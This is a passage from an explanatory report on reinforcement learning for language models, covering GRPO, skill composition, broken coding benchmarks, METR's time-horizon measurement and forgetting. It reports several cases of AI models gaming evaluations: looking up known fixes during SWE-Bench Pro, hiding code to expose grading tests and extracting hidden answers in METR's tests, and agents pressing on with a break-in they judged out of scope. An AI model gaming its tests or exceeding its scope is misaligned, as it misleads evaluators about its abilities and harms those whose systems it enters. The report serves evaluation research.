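The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an illegal shortcut could earn it too. A simpler method, which imitates only the model's successful attempts, produced many illegal shortcuts and stopped improving early. GRPO produced few, because it also discourages steps that appear in failed attempts. In the two-in-eight example, suppose an illegal shortcut appears in one of the two successes and four of the six failures. Its advantage is +1.73 in the success and −0.58 in each failure, for a total of about −0.58, so GRPO discourages the shortcut, while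 imitating the successes copies it.

The hardest problems in this experiment were hard only because of the length limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. RL therefore taught it a shorter method for a familiar task, but Abdulsalam and colleagues could verify that the model had never seen that method in pre-training.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. Supervised examples first taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL training with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also applied one shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, although neither the examples nor the RL training had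 required it. The made-up gate names make it less likely that the model was recalling simplifications from its pre-training, but they don't rule it out.

### Learning to combine skills

Shortcuts of this kind combine rules the model already knows. If RL could combine skills dependably, a developer might train each skill separately and let the model put them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can, using operations on lists and other data structures. A single-skill task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 in [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then ask it to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

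An experiment by He and colleagues compared two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on single operations and the other on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on single operations improved on those but gained little on sequences. The copy trained on sequences improved on them and mostly matched the other copy on single operations. On tasks that required working on several branches and merging the results, both copies performed the single operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations fell to nearly zero as the combined problems grew longer.

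Small errors explain part of the gap. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time completes 30 in a row only 55% of the time. A sequence also puts the model in situations that single operations never include, such as switching from insertion to deletion on a list it has just changed. A bound on the failure rate, proved by He and colleagues, reflects both causes. It equals the error rate on single operations times a factor at least as large as the number of steps, and larger if the single-operation training rarely covered the situations that come up.

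Training on sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that required a skill the model had not practised, such as working with points in several dimensions. He and colleagues started from models already trained by others to follow instructions, so they could not tell which combinations the models had met before. They repeated the list experiments with two other model families and found the same asymmetry. The results of a pilot study on calls to software tools were consistent with this, but evidence from realistic tasks is still limited.

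Practice on combined problems also mattered in other experiments. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the answer to the first supplied a number for the second. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains from RL on isolated mathematical skills, but near-zero accuracy in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

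### Why a few successes make the difference

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills that it has only practised separately. Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that it can. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of algebra problems. RL extended the model's ability from two-part chains to longer ones, but it did not help a model that had mastered the parts and never seen a chain.

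*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both. A model can have all the skills a problem needs and still never combine them in a single attempt, which leaves RL with no success to reinforce. If the model succeeds even rarely, RL can build on those successes.

Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two operations. Qu then gave every copy the same GRPO training and tested it on 150 new combinations, with 64 attempts at each.

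| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Gemma improved without any combined examples, but this is less of a counterexample than it first appears. Qu found that before RL began, Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, yet RL raised the success rate to nearly half. "What the model sometimes produces" can therefore include outputs so rare that an ordinary test would miss them.

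This also limits how well the theory can predict results. A developer who saw Gemma's zero on the test problems would have expected RL to fail. Qu also found that some models could use the second operation inside a combination but failed when asked to use it alone, so testing skills separately does not reliably show which ones a model has. The models and tasks were very simple, and real mathematics does not divide neatly into two operations.

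The principle has a firm basis in the update rule. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the wider debate unresolved, cites a proof that methods of this family make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Strictly, this rules out almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice, though, a correct answer may be too unlikely to appear in the number of attempts a developer can run.

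### Supplying the first successes

When a model never succeeds, a developer can show it how. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round, they:

1. gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find which ones it could barely solve or not solve at all;
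2. trained it on a teacher's written solutions to 20 problems near that boundary;
3. applied GRPO to problems in a range of difficulty that still produced some successes.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely around that average. It raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37% and lowered the Llama model's on MATH500 from 74% to 55%. Whether RL expands or shrinks the range of problems a model can solve evidently depends a lot on the model.

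Cai and colleagues counted 538 problems in total that the base models could not solve, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. After the curriculum, the total unsolved was 350, so the models must also have become unable to solve 38 problems that they could solve before. These counts are approximate. For one Qwen model, the count is 86 unsolved problems, but the published percentages imply about 53.

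The starting scores are a bigger concern. One of the five models had already learned from R1's reasoning, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered its scores, and learning to work within that limit could explain some of the gain.

The curriculum also does not show what reward can do alone. The teacher's 60 solutions may have given the model reasoning it lacked, and the main comparison does not include a model trained only on those solutions. Still, 60 is a small number, which fits Qu's finding that a little guidance can be enough for RL to build on.

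### How much the limit matters

Even if RL only made existing abilities reliable, that would be valuable. Most users ask a question once and act on the answer. They can't use a base model that is right in five of 256 attempts unless they can recognize those five. In the olympiad results in the table above, the trained model is right almost three times as often as the base model on unfamiliar problems when asked once, even though its results at 256 attempts look like a failure.

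Making existing skills more reliable can also produce successes that look like new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 30-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts, so it has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, without teaching any new kind of step, the model completes all 30 in 21% of single attempts.

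Losing rare solutions is a real disadvantage when answers are easy to check. A company that can test thousands of programs automatically might prefer a model that solves more problems in 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the base model solves only occasionally, which are the ones where repeated attempts are most useful. The loss can also hold back later training, because RL has no successful attempts to reinforce on a problem that the model no longer solves. A common safeguard, the KL penalty, may make the loss worse. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, the model's pass@1 stayed about the same but its pass@128 was much lower.

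RL can discover new strategies, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Yue and colleagues see two differences between this and RLVR. Go has far fewer possible moves than a language model has possible answers, so a program can explore it from scratch. And the pre-training that lets a language model earn its first rewards also steers its attempts toward familiar kinds of answers.

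Another advantage of Go is that every game has a winner, so even a program that plays at random earns some rewards. If its opponent improves at the same rate, its chance of winning stays near one half. The program can therefore keep strengthening moves that it makes only sometimes, and each improvement lets it find new ones. A fixed set of mathematics problems does not adjust to the program's ability in this way.

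Developers can imitate part of this by choosing new problems as the model improves, as Cai and colleagues did. The controlled studies suggest this would let RL add abilities, but they used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. None of these studies shows how far the much longer training runs at leading companies have already taken models beyond their base models' abilities.

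## What happens when developers train toward benchmarks

Outsiders judge the leading companies' models mostly by benchmark scores, which have risen fast. Sutskever doubts that the scores mean as much as they seem to. In November 2025 he told Patel that models do very well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The fix introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, the model brings back the first.

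### Choosing training tasks with the tests in mind

Sutskever offered two explanations. One is that RL makes models too single-minded. The other is that developers "inadvertently" train toward the tests. Pre-training leaves them little to choose because they want all the text they can get, but for RL they have to decide which tasks to build. Sutskever has heard that every company has teams producing new ones. Those teams want the model to look good on release day, so they ask what training would help with the tests. If models also generalize poorly from the tasks they practice, they can score well and still do everyday work clumsily.

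Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorizing every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

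Patel said that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers". Sutskever said more cautiously, "I think that is something that happens." He gave no examples, and outsiders can rarely check because companies seldom publish their training tasks. Microsoft AI says it built its coding tasks from fixes to public software, which is also how the best-known coding benchmarks were built. That fits Sutskever's suspicion, but such fixes come with ready-made tests, so a developer with no interest in benchmarks might choose them too.

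The analogy explains why a score can overstate general ability, but it doesn't show that practice does harm. The first student may still be a better programmer than he was before the 10,000 hours.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without building any training tasks for it, by choosing the version that scores highest. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves a version's score by one point. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 1.9 points above its true level. If the company chooses that version, it has selected for the benchmark score even though the score wasn't used in training.

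### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public Python projects. For each task, a model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. The model writes a change without seeing the tests, and passes only if every test succeeds. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped relying on the scores.

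OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests check three repairs, although the description specifies only one.

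Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that had no inside knowledge and failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models had information about the tasks that wasn't in the descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a setting around that time. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

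OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, although OpenAI used another model to check for that.

Such leaks can come from pre-training on public code, so they are weak evidence for Sutskever's suspicion about RL tasks. The faulty tests matter more to reward training, because a developer who builds training tasks the same way will reward models for guessing what a project's programmers happened to write.

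Tests can also be too lenient. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect changes that would still pass. He found them for 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and for 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments. With only 20 tasks, the true share in R2E-Gym could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models scored about 14 points higher on the leniently tested tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. Lenient tests probably explain part of that gap, but those tasks may also be easier than their ratings suggest.

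OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). These percentages would be higher if any of the 445 tasks that passed the filter were also broken.

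For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose lenient tests as the most common fault. That leaves about 25% with faults that tend to make correct work fail, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of those would score no more than about 75%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, remembered the answer, or looked it up.

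### Looking up the answer during the test

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. To measure how often this happens, Cursor had an AI agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without showing the agent which attempts had passed (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, June 2026). The agent concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out, usually by finding it on the web.

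Cursor then removed the project histories and blocked nearly all internet access. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

The 63% figure sounds worse than the 14-point loss because the model often copied answers it could have found by itself. It had looked up the repair for roughly 55% of all tasks. If sealing the test affected only those tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of them without the lookup.

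The effect on comparisons between models is more serious. Jain also reports results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages:

| Model and setting | Ordinary test | Rank | Sealed test | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 10 | 75.2% | 11 |
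| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the ordinary test but by only six in the sealed test, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two models disappears when the test is sealed.

Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it gains from doubts about public ones. But it also reported that its own model had the largest loss in the study, which makes the audit more credible. The size of the losses depends partly on the instructions, since models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

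Whether looking up an existing fix counts as cheating depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A programmer at work should check whether somebody has already fixed the bug. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this, but a score that mixes searching with repairing is a poor measure of how a model will handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### Three readings for one model

Sealing the test is of little use if the model attacks the test itself. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

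| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest reading puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. The tasks METR tested take people between a few minutes and a day, so the highest reading is far beyond any of them.

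The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 90% if cheating counts as success. Leaving them out favors a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, though it looks neutral. Counting them as failures underrates a model that cheats where it could have succeeded honestly, as Opus 4.8 often did in Cursor's audit.

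METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's result doesn't show how OpenAI chose its training tasks, but the US standards agency NIST warns that models may have had chances to learn such tricks during training.

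### Equal scores and different behavior

Even a fairly earned score on a sound test leaves much of a model's behavior undetermined. A study by 40 Google researchers made this point about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, not about RL. MIT Technology Review covered the study under a headline much like the critics' charge today, *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed* (Heaven, 2020).

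D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses new examples of the same kind as the training data. Developers treat these models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently in use. This problem is separate from the one researchers already knew about, that a model can fail when the world differs from its training data.

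In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random numbers used at the start. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. A copy one standard deviation above that average scored around 22%, and a copy one below it scored around 17%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

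D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system for detecting eye disease. Ten versions did about equally well on the usual test, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Poor data alone cannot explain these differences, because all ten versions were trained on the same images.

The headline overstated the study's findings. The study showed that the usual test is not enough to choose a model, and it recommended also testing whatever behavior matters in use. It suggested that better behavior need not lower the score on the usual test. Even so, the notice for a talk on the subject said that there was "no known cure" (D'Amour 2021, *The Way We Train AI is Fundamentally Flawed*).

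Some of the same researchers later found underspecification in the reward models used for RLHF. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, changing only the random starting points and the order or selection of data. On the usual test, models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two same-size models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. RL increased the disagreement because it pushed the language model toward answers that one particular reward model scored highly.

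One remedy is to combine the scores of five reward models and mark an answer down when they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the five models sometimes made the same mistake. Language models trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality still wrote ones that were too long. An additional reward model or benchmark therefore helps only if its errors differ from those of the others.

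### Marking that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this scoring a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score less than an answer containing invented facts.

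Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. Another answers the same 60 correctly but guesses on the other 40 and gets eight right. The second model scores 68 and the first scores 60, even though the second also gives 32 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and a mistake would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

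$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

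With this penalty, the honest model still scores 60, while the guessing model falls to 68 − 96 = −28.

Rewards in RL often have the same fault as the benchmarks. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in seven of eight attempts and luckily guesses the right answer in the eighth. Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO reinforces the guess and discourages the honest answers. If the guess is wrong, all eight attempts earn 0 and nothing changes, so training never discourages guessing in favor of honesty.

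A developer cannot simply copy the exam penalty into GRPO, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers. In a group with one guess and seven "I don't know" answers, a right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. In such groups, training favors guessing whenever the guess is right more than half the time, whatever threshold the developer wanted. Removing the division restores the intended threshold.

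Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training, as well as rewards, leads models to invent facts, because a model has no pattern to learn from when a fact appears only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also cite evidence that RLHF has reduced some kinds of falsehood. They object to how developers score answers, which developers can change without giving up rewards.

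### From test scores to finished software

If scores have risen faster than usefulness, the gap should show in what people produce with the models. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

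Using all the tools together raised the number of commits (recorded code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because the 180% includes agents that work unattended. Those agents cannot release software themselves, and the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

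Demirer and colleagues argue that people still have to review changes, test products and decide what to release, so faster code-writing leads to a queue at the next stage. They don't blame benchmarks, and the same queue would form even with a perfect code-writing model. The study therefore doesn't directly test Sutskever's explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either. Code that needs careful checking makes the queue longer, and Demirer told Eastwood that people have to do some of the later work because AI is not good at it. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they had no data on programs that companies write for their own use.

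One of their results favors the defenders of benchmarks. The effect on coding activity grew as major models launched, so the newer models changed how much code people wrote at work as well as benchmark scores.

### What defenders can say for benchmarks

Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody could have measured the progress of the past few years or discovered the faults in these tests. A benchmark can be useful for a time even if developers later exhaust it. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave "a strong signal" at first. The sealed results from Cursor also show that Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.6, though by less than the ordinary scores suggested.

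Many of the faults have practical remedies. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later project history that models were searching. OpenAI notes that capable models now make it cheaper to find broken tasks, and it wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Expert grading costs more than running unit tests, and polished work can mislead reviewers, as the robot claw misled its evaluators.

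Keeping tasks private prevents leaks and lookups, but it does not stop the owner from training toward them. Cursor owns both CursorBench and the Composer models, so its staff can choose training tasks with that test in mind. The better safeguard is for someone else to write new tasks after training ends. If a model gained 20 points on the public benchmark but only five on equally difficult new tasks, that gap would be the evidence now missing for Sutskever's suspicion.

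## Whether narrow reward training makes the whole model brittle

In his autumn 2026 essay *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu suspects that each round of narrow training distorts the whole model. That would be more serious than a gap between benchmark scores and everyday work, which training toward benchmarks may create without making the model worse than it was before. Acemoglu compares the models to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, and he doesn't take the recent break-ins by AI agents as a sign that models have become too advanced to control.

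### The steps of the argument

His argument runs as follows:

1. Companies use RL to maximize imperfect measures, such as user approval, completion of simple tasks and benchmark scores.
2. A model needs specific training for coding, legal work or advanced mathematics. Companies give all of this training to one model, so each round readjusts the parameters of the entire network.
3. In each round, the model may reach its high score through a type of overfitting.
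4. The abilities it gains this way may distort its performance in general, often in ways nobody can foresee.
5. The result is a "brittle house of cards", which becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it.
6. Companies should therefore choose simpler measures that are harder to game, and confine models to narrow domains.

Acemoglu acknowledges that the overfitting step is uncertain. He writes that current practice "raises the possibility" of overfitting and that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. He draws his house of cards conclusion only "if my suspicion is correct". Social Europe, which also published the essay, put the point more firmly in its summary, with the words "Overfitting erodes generality".

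The evidence in the essay mostly supports the first step. Acemoglu quotes reasoning in which an agent in the Hugging Face attack identified the attack as out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. He also quotes Anthropic blaming its own models' break-ins on "recklessness". In both cases, models pursued a task too far rather than failing because the task had changed slightly. The Hugging Face agents were alarmingly capable in another company's systems.

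### Overfitting, forgetting and brittleness

The essay's argument depends on three separate faults. Overfitting is the cause, forgetting is the distortion, and brittleness is the outcome. A model overfits if it does much better on its training tasks than on new tasks of the same kind. It forgets if training makes it lose an ability. It is brittle if it does well on tasks like those it trained on but fails on modest variations of them.

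A model can have any one of these faults without the others. The invented scores below are for a model that has trained on questions about contracts:

| Questions | Before training | After, if it overfits | After, if it forgets | After, if it is brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract questions used in training | 50% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| New contract questions of the same kind | 50% | 52% | 80% | 80% |
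| Contract questions with one legal rule changed | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Arithmetic | 60% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

A researcher who tests only new contract questions would notice the overfitting but miss the forgetting and the brittleness. The house-of-cards picture also requires at least one of those two faults to get worse with more rounds of training.

### How much RL overfits

Some overfitting is real. Late in Yue and colleagues' long GRPO run, the model improved mainly on the problems it kept practicing.

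Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) found a way to set an upper limit on how much a model could have memorized during training in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a short file can describe everything that training changed, the model can't have memorized hundreds of thousands of answers. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using RLVR, then trained a compact version to reproduce its skills, keeping the original parameters frozen and adjusting only 3,984 added numbers. After rounding, the numbers for mathematics fit into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte.

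With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the compact model's accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least its measured accuracy minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}} + \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $C$ is the length of the file in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems. The researchers measured accuracy on a sample of $m_0$ of those problems, using $n$ answers to each. For mathematics, with $m$ = 456,285, $m_0$ = 4,096, $n$ = 64 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the deduction is about 11 percentage points. A file ten times as long would raise the deduction to about 30 points.

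Even after the deduction, the compact models beat the base model by 9 to 51 points in all four domains tested: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL database queries. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary RL-trained models, because describing their changes takes far too many bits. But the compact versions kept 84% to 97% of the ordinary models' accuracy, so most of that accuracy can't have depended on memorized answers.

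### Whether the gains reach other domains

Zhu and colleagues also tested each compact model in the three domains it had not trained on. In nine of the twelve pairings, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's score. Training on mathematics transferred best, with gains in all three other domains, including 25.9 points in general knowledge.

The model trained on SQL had the worst result, falling to 21.0% in mathematics from the base model's 25.0%. That 4.0-point loss probably overstates the damage, because 21.0% is a guaranteed minimum. At 95% confidence, the formula for other domains deducts about 2.4 points from the measured score, so the measured loss would be below two points.

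The gains may overstate RL's benefits too, because the general-knowledge test counts an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular marker, and training on mathematics also trains the model to do this. Zhu and colleagues also cite Hu and others (2025), who found that RLVR's gains were fragile on unfamiliar data.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared narrow and open-ended training more directly. They gave copies of another 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model 5,000 prompts or examples each, and then tested every copy on several kinds of work:

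| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 43.4% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| RL on mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 43.4% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| RL on conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 49.0% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| Imitation of mathematics solutions | 65.8% | 10.1% | 62.2% | 5.2% |
| Imitation of conversations | 46.2% | 30.8% | 64.6% | 2.6% |

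RL on mathematics alone made the model much better at programming and didn't reduce its science score. It also improved the model's conversation, though by less than half as much as RL on conversation did. By contrast, training the model to copy mathematics solutions caused the damage that Acemoglu fears, cutting its science score by three quarters.

A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so almost any practice at answering them may help, whatever the subject. A model that already answers well has less room to improve and can get worse by a larger amount. Yin and colleagues also used another AI model to judge the conversations. A different judge gave much lower scores (8.9% for RL on mathematics and 21.9% for RL on conversation) but ranked the two in the same order.

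### What RL does to earlier abilities

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions. For each of three tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools), they trained dozens of copies with different settings, some by GRPO and some by imitation. They then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

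As RL raised the score on the new task, scores on the older tasks hardly changed. When imitation raised the new score to a similar level, the model lost some of its older abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with substantial losses.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL ends at a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the model gives 60% and 5% of the time, and it answers wrongly the other 35%. RL reinforces the correct answers as they come up, so the model tends toward giving the common one about 92% of the time and the rare one 8%. If the model instead imitates a textbook that always uses the rare answer, it ends up always giving that answer. Both models are always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.43 after RL and 3.0 after imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting,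 that policy-gradient training ends at the policy with the smallest divergence among those that are always right. A KL penalty doesn't explain the result, since they trained without one.

How well a model keeps its old abilities depends more on the source of the answers it trains on than on the reward. A simpler method, which only imitates the model's own correct attempts, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. So did training a fresh copy to imitate the answers of an RL-trained model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a separate study, also found more forgetting after imitation than after RL across several tasks and models.

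These experiments also bear on Acemoglu's point that companies readjust the whole network. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that RL changes parameters widely. But in a small image-recognition experiment, the total size of the changes accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% (71% in the language models). A large change to the parameters can be harmless if the model's answers stay much the same. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a 3-billion-parameter model, RL left more of the original circuits intact than imitation did, although the model learned the new task more slowly with RL.

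### Five rounds of training in a row

Acemoglu worries about repeated rounds of training, but *RL's Razor* tested only one. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models that read both images and text and trained them on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have already seen older ones in pre-training, which would make the skills easier to keep.

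The results below are for a model with 4 billion parameters. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is a method that Luo and colleagues designed to prevent forgetting.

| Method | Average score just after learning each task | Average on the same tasks after all five | Average on outside benchmarks (59.5% before training) |
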